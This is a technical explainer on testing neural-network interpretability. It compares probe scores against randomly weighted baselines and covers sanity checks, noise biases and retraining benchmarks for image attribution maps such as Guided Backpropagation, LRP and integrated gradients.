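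Averaging over tokens favours the random networks. If each token's vector identifies the token, the average of the vectors roughly records which words the sentence contains, and words such as "awful" and "wonderful" are good clues to a reviewer's opinion. The average keeps little of the word order that distinguishes "not bad, actually good" from "not good, actually bad". A trained network can add the effect of "not" to the vector for "good" before the averaging, but the probe may need this for only a few reviews.

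The effect of the sample size is less clear. Zhang and Bowman's results suggest that a small dataset should favour the trained network, which makes the tie more surprising. But each probe had only 900 training sentences for vectors of 768 numbers, few enough for a linear probe to fit almost any labels. Its score on new sentences then depends heavily on how strongly training penalises large weights, and a poorly chosen penalty could hide a difference between the networks. Repeating the experiment with several thousand more sentences would test whether it did.

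Training can improve a probe's score even when the score is statistically indistinguishable from those of random networks. Suppose the random networks average 70%, with a standard deviation of two points, and a trained layer scores 72%. About one random network in six would do at least as well, so the difference would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, although training may have added two points. To claim that training made no difference, a researcher would need to estimate the difference and show that any plausible value is too small to matter. The sentiment result supports only the narrower claim that these probe scores are not good evidence that BERT's training made sentiment easier to read.

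On parts of speech, accuracy was highest in the middle layers, and only those layers scored significantly above the random networks. Effect sizes were also much smaller against the random networks than against a baseline that always gives the most common tag. Méloux and colleagues warn against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of that information is already available from the embeddings and survives random layers. A trained layer can contain all of it and still not beat the random networks, because the comparison measures only what the trained model adds. For contrast, they suggest a task that a linear probe can't solve from the tokens alone.

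This result is hard to reconcile with Zhang and Bowman's. Their smallest probe dataset was about the same size, roughly 400 sentences, and even the trained embeddings beat the random ones by ten points, so BERT's early layers might be expected to do the same. One possible reason for the difference is that BERT splits rare words into pieces that recur in other words, which leaves fewer unfamiliar tokens in the test data. Another is that the training and test data overlap. If the 500 sentences come from a few news articles, the same names and phrases will appear in both, which helps a probe that memorises.

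The third experiment tests whether Pythia-160m, a small language model, represents where places are. Its measure is R², the share of the variation in the places' coordinates that the probe predicts, which would be 1 for a perfect probe. R² was about 0.45 for the trained embeddings alone and fell to about 0.38 after all the randomised layers. It was somewhat higher in the trained layers than in the randomised ones, and by the final layers the gap was about 25 standard deviations.

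A probe can predict location well from the embeddings partly because names contain clues to it. "San" and "Saint" are common in some regions and rare in others, as are endings such as "-ville" and "-burg". Training may also have put more specific knowledge into the embeddings, such as the location of a well-known city. Randomising the embeddings as well would show how much a probe can learn from the name pieces alone.

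A lead of 25 standard deviations may be small in terms of R², because its size depends on how much the random networks' scores vary. These networks all share the same embeddings and receive the same names, so their scores may vary very little. If the standard deviation were 0.002, for example, the lead would be only 0.05 in R².

Méloux and colleagues conclude that the model learns to encode space beyond what is in its embeddings. To support this, a trained layer must beat the embeddings as well as the random layers. A trained layer with an R² of 0.42, for example, would beat the random final layer (0.38) but still do worse than the embeddings (0.45).

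They also claim that no dead-salmon results can remain once the test uses fully randomised networks. But their own statistical guarantee still allows up to 5% of random networks to pass at a threshold of 0.05, and testing every layer without a correction gives each network several chances to pass.

### Properties that the task did not require

A trained network may beat the random-weights baseline on a property it doesn't need for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander and colleagues tested this by making a property useless during training rather than randomising the weights. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence had its main verb in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Other versions had only singular subjects or only singular objects. For comparison, they trained networks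 on equally large samples in which the property varied.

They then probed all the networks on sentences with both values of the property. The words that carried the property, such as the main verbs for tense, differed between the training and test data, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising them. The table shows the probe's accuracy, in per cent, for a bidirectional LSTM that averages its vectors over the sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

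| Property | Pretrained embeddings: varied | Pretrained embeddings: constant | Random initial embeddings: varied | Random initial embeddings: constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Keeping the property constant made almost no difference to probe scores. Tense was as easy to read from the LSTM whose task never required it as from the one whose task might have. Results for the other networks were similar, with scores falling by at most 2.6 points. A probe's score is therefore a poor guide to what a task requires.

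The embeddings mattered much more. Networks that started with pretrained word vectors scored about 10 to 20 points higher in the table than networks that started with random ones and adjusted them during training. The pretrained vectors had already been trained on other text, so a probe on the finished network measures the results of both rounds of training. Researchers face the same problem when they choose between a baseline with trained embeddings and one with random embeddings.

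Even with random initial embeddings, the probes scored 63% to 69%. Ravichander and colleagues describe this as networks learning to encode properties they don't need. But the comparison doesn't include an untrained LSTM, which might score just as high by passing on other words that correlate with the property, such as "yesterday" for tense. The experiment shows that a probe can decode the property even when the network doesn't need it, but not whether training put it there.

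Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a network compares the first letters of two strings of *a*s and *b*s. In one version, they inserted the letter *c* at a random place in half of the strings. The *c* had no connection with the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. When they reduced the LSTM from 600 units to as few as 10, accuracy on the task stayed about the same but the probe found the *c* less often. They suggest that networks with less capacity are less likely to encode irrelevant information. Smaller vectors may also retain less of the input, and probing untrained LSTMs of the same sizes would show how much of the decline has nothing to do with training.

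## Do attribution maps change when the weights are randomised?

Researchers can test an attribution method by comparing its maps before and after randomising a network's weights. If the new weights change the network's output, the map should change as well. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* applied this test to image classifiers and found that some popular methods produce much the same map for a trained network and a largely random one.

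### The methods

Most of the classifiers were convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels under each filter at every position. A function called a ReLU then keeps the positive sums and sets the negative ones to zero. The last layer gives every class a score, and a map explains one of these scores, S. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards from S to the pixels, one layer at a time.

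| Method | Score of pixel i |
|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂S/∂xᵢ |
| Gradient times input | xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ |
| Integrated gradients | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average of ∂S/∂xᵢ along the straight path from x′ to x |
| SmoothGrad | The average of ∂S/∂xᵢ over copies of the image with random noise added |
| Guided Backpropagation | As for the gradient, but the backward pass also sets negative values to zero at every ReLU |
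| GradCAM | ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ), enlarged to the size of the image |
| Guided GradCAM | The GradCAM score × the Guided Backpropagation score |

In integrated gradients, x′ is the reference input, an "empty" image, usually all zeros. In GradCAM, Aₖ is a coarse grid that records where in the image the k-th filter of the last convolutional layer responded, and αₖ is the average gradient of S over that grid. Because the grid is coarse, GradCAM highlights a blurry region rather than single pixels.

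Plain gradient maps look like speckled noise, while Guided Backpropagation produces clean outlines of objects. The extra step that removes the noise also discards evidence against the class. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists this as a clear drawback of the method.

### Randomising the network from the output down

Adebayo and colleagues tested Inception v3, a large network trained on the photographs of ImageNet. They also trained a small convolutional network and a multi-layer perceptron, which has no convolutions, on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the clothing pictures of Fashion MNIST. Their main test, cascading randomisation, works as follows:

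1. Compute the map of an image for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the map of the same image again.
3. Leave that layer random, randomise the one before it as well, and repeat until no trained weights remain. In Inception v3 this took 17 stages, because the team randomised whole blocks of layers at a time.
4. Compare the map from each stage with the original.

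In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in all the others. This isolates the effect of each layer, whereas a late stage of the cascade combines the effects of many layers.

They compared the maps using four measures. Two are versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how the two maps rank the pixels by score. One version keeps the signs of the scores, and the other uses absolute values, which ignore whether a pixel counted for or against the class. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small windows of the two maps. The fourth compares histograms of gradients, which summarise the directions of the edges in each part of a map. They used SSIM and the histograms only on ImageNet, because these measures suit natural images. When at least one map in a pair was random noise, all four measures were close to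 zero (at most 0.078).

The gradient and GradCAM maps changed as soon as the top layers were randomised, while the Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps barely changed. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the object in the photograph remained visible after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high, but the signed rank correlation fell to about zero. On Inception v3, the signed curves for these two methods coincide with that of the plain gradient. The two methods therefore pass if the signs are taken seriously, though someone judging the maps by eye would probably say that they failed. Randomising single layers gave the same overall pattern.

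GradCAM's result also depends on the measure. Its SSIM on Inception v3 stayed near the top of the chart, as did those of Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM. GradCAM's maps are smooth and often largely blank, which probably makes any two of them look alike when compared in small windows.

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that a bug in the code had kept the published Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps identical even when early layers were random. In the paper's own experiments, the Guided Backpropagation map stayed the same when the last layer was randomised, so the finding that the map does not change holds for later layers but is less secure for a completely random network. Adebayo and colleagues show a bone X-ray whose Guided Backpropagation map looks the same for a network trained to estimate age and for one with entirely random weights,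 but the bug may have affected that picture too.

A peer reviewer of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* had noticed that the submitted Guided GradCAM maps looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the Guided Backpropagation maps. Guided GradCAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the GradCAM map, so the two should not match where GradCAM gives a score of zero. It is unclear whether both problems had the same cause.

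### Retraining the network on permuted labels

Randomising the weights destroys everything the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues' other test trains the network on shuffled labels, which destroys only the connection between the images and their labels. This differs from the shuffled-label control for probes, which leaves the network unchanged and trains only the probe on shuffled labels.

The team permuted the training labels of MNIST and Fashion MNIST and trained each network until it predicted more than 95% of them correctly. A network can reach this accuracy only by memorising the images, and on new images these networks did no better than guessing. The team then computed maps of the same test images for a network trained on the true labels and one trained on the permuted labels. They illustrate the reasoning with CT scans. If a map stays the same after someone assigns the diagnoses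 at random, it explained nothing about how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the GradCAM maps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, many scores changed sign, but the shape of the digit remained. An analyst who saw only the memorising network's map could easily have accepted it as a real explanation.

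This test is harder to interpret than the one with random weights. One reviewer pointed out that the features that help a network classify an image may also help it memorise the image. A memorising network might therefore use the same strokes of a digit as a normal one, and a faithful method would then give similar maps for both.

### When the input dominates the map

Integrated gradients and gradient times input both multiply a gradient by the input, or by its difference from the reference input. If most of the input is zero, most of the map is zero, whatever the gradient. A row of ten pixels with a white stroke (1) on a black background (0) illustrates this. The vectors u and v represent the gradients of two unrelated networks.

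| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image x | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient u | 2 | −2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient v | 2 | 2 | −2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Map x × u | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Map x × v | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two gradients are unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.02 for signed values and 0 for absolute values. Multiplying each gradient by the image gives a signed correlation of 0 but raises the correlation of absolute values to 0.88. Both resulting maps show the image's stroke in the middle of an otherwise blank row.

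This matches what happened to integrated gradients and gradient times input in the cascade. Randomising the weights scrambled the signs of the attributions, which removed the signed correlation. It left the zeros in place, so the maps still looked similar and their absolute values remained correlated.

Photographs contain few exact zeros, but a weaker version of the effect remains. The magnitude of each score is the pixel value's magnitude times the gradient's, so two maps of the same photograph always share the pixel factor. Their similarity depends on how strongly that factor varies across the image. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied ImageNet images by pairs of random vectors and report that the input dominated the product there too. A reviewer had expected strong noise to disrupt the rank correlation on such images. The reviewer thought the underlying problem was that these methods treat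 zero as special. That makes some sense in MNIST, where zero means no ink, but black in a photograph is not an absence of anything.

### Why a random filter draws edges

The resemblance between maps and outlines can also come from the convolution. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network with a single 3 × 3 filter w, followed by a ReLU and a sum over all positions. A pixel lies under the filter at nine positions, and its gradient is

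∂S/∂xᵢⱼ = the sum of aₖₗ × wₖₗ over those nine positions

Here aₖₗ is 1 if the weighted sum at that position was positive, and so passed the ReLU, and 0 otherwise. The pixel's brightness affects the gradient only by helping to determine which of these sums are positive.

In an area of uniform brightness, the weighted sum is the same everywhere, so either all nine positions pass or none do, and every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge, only some positions pass, so the gradient differs from that of the surrounding pixels.

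A one-dimensional version has a filter with three weights, say −2 for the left pixel, 1 for the pixel itself and 0.5 for the right pixel. The row of pixels below is dark on the left and bright on the right, and continues past each end at that end's brightness.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Weighted sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
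| Passes the ReLU | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

For example, pixel 5 gets 1 from the position centred on it, 0.5 from the position centred on pixel 4, and nothing from the position centred on pixel 6, which did not pass. The map is blank except around the edge, although nobody trained the filter to find edges.

Not every filter does this. If all three weights were positive, every position would pass and the map would be flat. One reviewer called the analysis "rather hand wavy" and noted that the single-layer maps also mark areas such as vegetation. Another reviewer thought that a one-layer convolutional network is a kind of edge detector, so a map full of edges describes it correctly. Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that a similar principle may apply to deeper networks.

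They also compare the maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses no network or training data. The detector's output looks very similar to some of the maps, and multiplying an image by that output gives pictures much like those of Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM.

A faithful map can also resemble an edge detector's output, because trained networks do rely on edges. Changing the weights helps distinguish a faithful map from a useless one. An edge detector gives the same outlines for any network, so a method whose outlines also stay the same when the weights change is no more informative about those weights than the edge detector is.

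### How Guided Backpropagation recovers the image

The single-filter example uses the plain gradient, which failed to produce clear outlines in large networks. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why Guided Backpropagation does produce them. They start with a network that has one layer of random filters, a ReLU and a final layer of random weights. For each patch y of the image, Guided Backpropagation adds up

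max(V, 0) × w, over all filters w whose weighted sum on y is positive

where V is the final weight for that filter at that position. A filter gives a positive sum only if it points at least roughly in the same direction as the patch. The filters that pass have nothing else in common, so their other differences cancel out.

Suppose a patch has two pixels with values (1, 0), and there are four filters: (0.8, 0.9), (1.1, −0.7), (0.5, −0.2) and (−0.6, 0.4). The last filter has a negative weighted sum on the patch, so it drops out. The average of the other three is (0.8, 0), which is the patch at lower brightness. With equal positive final weights, Guided Backpropagation would return this pattern.

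The plain gradient keeps the signs of the final weights, V. In a random network, about half of these weights are negative, so the copies of the patch cancel as well and only noise remains. Guided Backpropagation keeps only the positive weights, so it recovers the patch, and all the patches together form a picture of the input. The recovery is approximate, partly because a faint patch comes back as strongly as a bold one.

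This only works if there are enough filters for the size of the patch. With 256 filters of 7 × 7 pixels, Nie and colleagues got a recognisable cat from a random network. In a random network without convolutions, where each of 4,096 units received the entire image, Guided Backpropagation produced noise. Even 70,000 such units, on a smaller image, gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters. Random weights therefore don't produce the effect without the convolutional architecture.

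Training changes which patches appear. With random weights, VGG-16, a standard 16-layer image network, produced a map showing fine detail from the whole photograph. The trained network's map lacked much of the background, because trained filters respond mainly to edges and other specific patterns. This difference is evidence that Guided Backpropagation depends on the early weights, contrary to what the buggy maps suggested.

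The later layers' weights have little effect on the map. Nie and colleagues loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to a given layer and left the rest random. Once the trained part reached the last group of convolutional layers, the map looked almost the same as for the fully trained network. In the fully trained network, the modified gradients from different units in the first dense layer are nearly identical, so the layers above, which determine the predicted class, can do little except scale the map up or down.

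The map should therefore stay much the same when it is computed for a different class. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, maps for two randomly chosen classes differed far less with Guided Backpropagation than with the plain gradient. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed.

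### How later layers lose their influence

Several other methods replace the gradient with a quantity called relevance. They start with the score of one class and divide it among the units of the layer below, repeating this layer by layer down to the pixels. Sixt and colleagues analyse a common rule in which each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones. Since no share is negative, differences between classes average out as relevance passes down the layers.

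Suppose every layer has two units. Unit 1 passes 80% of its relevance to unit 1 of the layer below and 20% to unit 2, while unit 2 passes 40% to unit 1 and 60% to unit 2. All the relevance starts in unit 1 for class A and in unit 2 for class B. The table shows the share of relevance in unit 1 after a given number of layers.

| Layers passed | Class A | Class B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
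| 1 | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| 2 | 72% | 56% | 16 points |
| 3 | 68.8% | 62.4% | 6.4 points |
| 5 | 67.0% | 66.0% | 1.0 point |

After five layers, the two classes have almost the same map, with about two thirds of the attribution in unit 1 and one third in unit 2. The layers nearest the pixels determine this division.

Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The last layer then affects only the overall scale, which disappears when the researcher normalises the map for display. Where filters cover only small patches, convergence is slower and mostly local. The gradient does not have this problem because its matrices contain negative entries.

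The team tested the theory on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network, using 200 images. They sent pairs of random relevance vectors back from the final layer and measured the cosine similarity of the resulting vectors at the early layers. The similarity was at least 0.99 for nearly all the modified rules, including Deep Taylor Decomposition and common versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). With the same methods, maps for the correct class and a random class had an SSIM close to 1, while other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, one version of LRP gave almost the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles Spaniel".

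DeepLIFT was the only modified rule to pass. It propagates positive and negative relevance separately but lets each affect the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT failed too, which is good evidence that the missing negative relevance causes the problem. Their explanation is less complete for PatternAttribution and Guided Backpropagation. They could not prove convergence for PatternAttribution. Guided Backpropagation applies an extra ReLU, so its backward pass is not a product of matrices, and they rely on the analysis by Nie and colleagues.

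DeepLIFT passes this test, and the network's later layers keep their influence on its maps. But the maps may still mostly show the input image, since Adebayo and colleagues count DeepLIFT among the methods that approximate gradient times input.

Sixt and colleagues suggest two reasons why so few people had noticed. Nobody knows what the correct map would be, so when a map looks odd, it is easy to blame the network. The standard datasets also mostly contain one object per picture, so a method that outlines whatever is there will outline the right thing.

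### What a failed test rules out

Suppose a loading error leaves the last layer of a dog classifier with random weights. Its predictions are now no better than chance, but Guided Backpropagation still produces a clean outline of the dog. A developer who trusts the map will conclude that the network is using the right part of the picture and look for the error elsewhere. Adebayo and colleagues therefore consider a method that fails their tests inadequate for debugging a model. They also rule it out for explaining the relationship the model learned between inputs and outputs, and for finding outliers in the data.

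The conclusion should cover only the weights that don't affect the map. Guided Backpropagation responds to early filters, so it can still show something about the patterns they detect, but it cannot explain why the network predicted one class over another. Sixt and colleagues accept that this may not matter in some applications. In brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, for instance, local features predict the disease and it affects the whole brain, so there is little conflicting evidence that a map would need to distinguish.

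*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets these maps more favourably, as pictures of the input information used in a decision rather than as scores of importance. It notes that such methods have helped detect spurious correlations. But if a map highlights a hospital's stamp on an X-ray, and still highlights it after someone randomises the later layers, the map doesn't show that the diagnosis depended on the stamp.

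Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, proposed a modification that helps existing methods pass both tests. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that the choice of tasks had confounded the original results. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) still credits Guided Backpropagation with "higher interpretability quality" because its pictures are sharper. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, uses Guided Backpropagation as its example of a method that fails the sanity check.

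## Does passing the randomisation test make an attribution method reliable?

Passing the weight-randomisation test shows only that an attribution map depends in some way on the network's weights. A program could ignore the photograph, use the weights to seed a random number generator, and return the resulting noise as an attribution map. Any change to the weights would produce a completely different map, so the program would pass the test perfectly, although its maps explain nothing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* uses a failed test to rule methods out, but several later papers argue that even a failed test can be misleading.

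### Noise improves the score

Researchers have also used the test's similarity scores to rank methods, counting a lower similarity between the two maps as better. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that such a ranking favours noisy maps. SSIM, one of the usual measures, multiplies two terms for each small window of the maps A and B. The second term is

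(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the scores within the window, σ_AB is their covariance, which measures whether the two maps rise and fall together, and C is a constant. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the term is small. Binder and colleagues prove that, unless the covariance is negative, expected SSIM is at its minimum when the covariance is zero, as it is for random noise.

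Suppose a method's maps before and after randomisation have a correlation of 0.6, and someone adds independent noise to each. Noise with the same variance as the maps halves the correlation to 0.3, and noise with nine times the variance reduces it to 0.06. The noise makes the maps less informative but improves their score in the test, where a lower correlation is better.

Gradients in deep ReLU networks look much like noise because they change abruptly between neighbouring inputs. Gradient times input has the same problem, as do integrated gradients and SmoothGrad to a lesser degree. Their good scores on the randomisation test could therefore come from noise as well as from sensitivity to the weights, and the similarity score can't distinguish between the two.

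### How much should a map change?

The usual test randomises a network from the output down, so the early layers stay trained for most of the test. Binder and colleagues write such a network as g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained early layers and g is the random layers above them. If φ doesn't respond to the surface of a lake, no choice of g can make the output depend on it. A faithful attribution map should then leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation.

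In a test on VGG-16, the network was kept intact up to layer 12 and the rest was randomised with five different seeds. The LRP maps still marked facial features, hats and the outline of a fish, and gave little weight to the lake and the grass.

Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a unit in the first random layer receives two equally large groups of activations, one ten times as strong as the other. A theorem in the paper shows that when the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution is larger at most about 3% of the time. The theorem covers only a single unit, and the evidence for whole networks comes from examples.

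Randomising weights changes the output of some architectures even less. A ResNet has skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. When the team randomised one convolutional layer of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones. The part of the LRP map that came through the random weights changed a great deal, but it was too weak to alter the overall map much, and the part that came through the skip connection hardly changed. Since the network still behaved much as before, a faithful map should also change little.

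Several members of this team developed LRP, which had done poorly on the test, but that doesn't affect the mathematics. Their argument explains why some similarity should remain after randomisation. It doesn't weaken the finding by Nie and colleagues that Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly differ between classes, because that finding concerns a fully trained network.

The team's other evidence comes from occlusion. On 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, they took the 30 patches that a map scored highest, replaced them one after another with blurred copies, and recorded how far the prediction fell. It fell much further with Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP than with the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients, which reverses the ranking from the randomisation test. But blurring an object's sharp outlines probably lowers the prediction of almost any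 classifier, so an edge detector, which the comparison doesn't include, might also do well.

Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion creates implausible images and that the result depends on what replaces the patches. They recommend using the randomisation test only to check whether a map responds to the weights at all, not to rank methods that pass.

### One task is not enough

Even whether a method passes or fails can depend on the images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST picture contains only a digit. A random network may respond to the digit just as a trained one does, in which case two similar maps could both be correct. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both the images and what the trained network has learned.

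They therefore designed tasks for which a trained network should look somewhere different from a random one:

- They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to tell whether a digit was complete.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each MNIST picture. One network had to name the addition and another the digit, and both reached 99% accuracy.
- They placed a photograph from one group of five ImageNet classes, such as an espresso, beside one from another group, such as a baboon. The correct label always came from the first group. A ResNet-18 that they fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77%.

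The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both passed. For the fine-tuned ResNet-18, both methods highlighted the espresso but not the baboon. For the ResNet-18 before fine-tuning and for a random network, they highlighted both photographs.

One such task is enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the weights altogether. That claim is easy to refute, and Yona and Greenfeld themselves suggest that the test may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods. Their evidence is example maps judged by eye. They also compare whole networks, but the stronger criticism of Guided Backpropagation concerns the later layers. Training on the pairs could have changed the early filters, to which the method does respond. A stricter test would randomise only the last layers of the fine-tuned network and check whether the baboon is still not highlighted in the map.

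In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) varied the kind of data instead. They first computed integrated gradients for Inception with and without multiplying the gradient by the input. SSIM between the maps from before and after randomisation was almost half as high without the multiplication, so this step accounted for much of their similarity.

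They then fine-tuned BERT to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and randomised it from the top. Both versions of integrated gradients now changed, with a median cosine similarity close to zero. A token's embedding contains hundreds of numbers, and a text map adds their scores into one score per token. Positive and negative scores cancel in the sum, which the researchers think largely removes the influence of the input factor.

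The paper concludes that attribution maps are more sensitive to randomisation for text than for images. However, this conclusion relies on comparing structural similarity (SSIM) for images with cosine similarity for text. The median Spearman's rank correlation was close to zero for both, so the contrast may come from the choice of measure. The correlations varied more for text, as one would expect from short sentences. With seven tokens, the rank correlation of two unrelated maps has a standard deviation of about 0.4.

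BERT is small by current standards, and in this experiment it only chose between two labels. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about large language models that generate text, where each generated token has its own attribution map.

### Two repairs

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two new versions of the test. Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) makes 50 copies of the image, adds random noise to each and averages the 50 maps from the trained network. It does the same for the randomised network and compares the two averages. Averaging largely cancels the noise that differs from copy to copy.

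On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, averaging raised the SSIM of the gradient and SmoothGrad considerably but barely affected Guided Backpropagation and one version of LRP. This supports the claim that noise had made the gradient methods look better than they should have. But the largest gap between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Using up to 300 copies instead of 50 changed the results little, so this kind of noise probably explains only a small part of the gap.

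Efficient MPRT doesn't compare maps at all. It sorts the scores in a map into bins, calculates the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, and measures how much the entropy rises when the whole network becomes random:

score = (ξ of the random network's map − ξ of the trained network's map) / ξ of the trained network's map

Suppose a map has 100 pixels and four bins. If the trained network's map has 85, 5, 5 and 5 pixels in the bins, its entropy is 0.85 bits. If the random network's map has 40, 30, 20 and 10, its entropy is 1.85 bits, a rise of 118%. The idea is that a random network's predictions are less certain, so an explanation of them should contain less information. Pure noise has about the same entropy before and after randomisation, so it should score close to zero.

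| Objection to the original test | Smooth MPRT | Efficient MPRT |
|---|---|---|
| Noise lowers the similarity of two maps | Averages out part of the noise | Doesn't measure similarity |
| Randomising from the top leaves early features in place | Starts from the input | Randomises the whole network |
| Rescaling maps or dropping signs distorts the comparison | Still depends on these choices | Keeps signs and needs no separate rescaling |
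| The verdict depends on the task | Not solved | Not solved |

Efficient MPRT ranked Guided Backpropagation above the gradient methods, contrary to the original test. It also ranked random maps lower than the original test did. But in some settings GradCAM, SmoothGrad and one version of LRP scored slightly below random maps, and no method was best on every task.

Entropy depends on how many pixels have each attribution score, not on where those pixels are. If randomising the weights moved every highlighted pixel to the other side of the picture, the map would change completely, but its Efficient MPRT score would still be zero. Efficient MPRT therefore doesn't test whether a map depends on the weights, which is what the original test was designed to check.

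Hedström and colleagues also checked how reliable the three tests were, that is, whether their results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. Across 16 combinations of network, dataset and attribution methods, Efficient MPRT scored highest in nine, Smooth MPRT in seven and the original MPRT in none. All the scores were between 0.52 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect, and many of the differences were smaller than their standard deviations. A test that is reliable in this sense may still measure the wrong thing.

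### Deleting pixels and retraining

Another control keeps the trained weights and randomises the ranking of the pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call their version remove-and-retrain, or ROAR:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a given share of the highest-scoring pixels with a constant value.
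3. Train a new network of the same architecture on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with pixels ranked at random, and compare the losses in accuracy.

Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each method and each share of deleted pixels. Retraining matters because the original network was not trained on images with missing pixels and might fail for that reason alone.

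If a method finds important pixels, deleting them should reduce accuracy more than deleting random pixels. Across several large image datasets, only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared met this standard. Both compute gradients for noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, but VarGrad takes the variance of the resulting maps and SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random selection. The plain gradient had passed the weight-randomisation test, so passing that test does not guarantee passing the deletion test.

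Some of these methods also did badly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed when integrated gradients, Guided Backpropagation or DeepSHAP were used to select them. It fell sooner with GradCAM and three other methods. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also reports a poor result for integrated gradients, even though the method satisfies formal requirements such as completeness, meaning that its scores add up to the change in the output. The 2019 study left out ImageNet because the benchmark requires so much retraining.

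The benchmark is itself biased. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) altered finished maps without using the network or the data. These changes could not add any information about the network, yet they often improved the maps' scores. They trace the effect to a bias towards blurry maps, which they found on CIFAR-10, on two other image collections and in a related benchmark, ROAD. The same bias may explain why smoothing one map in the 2021 CIFAR-10 study brought its score up to GradCAM's.

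A blurry attribution map may beat random rankings through its shape alone, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. If every second pixel of a dog's face is deleted, the retrained network can recover much of the face from the pixels in between. Deleting the same number of pixels in one block removes half the face. Random rankings scatter the deletions, whereas a blurry map groups them together. A fairer control would use random maps that are just as blurry, for example by applying one image's map to another image.

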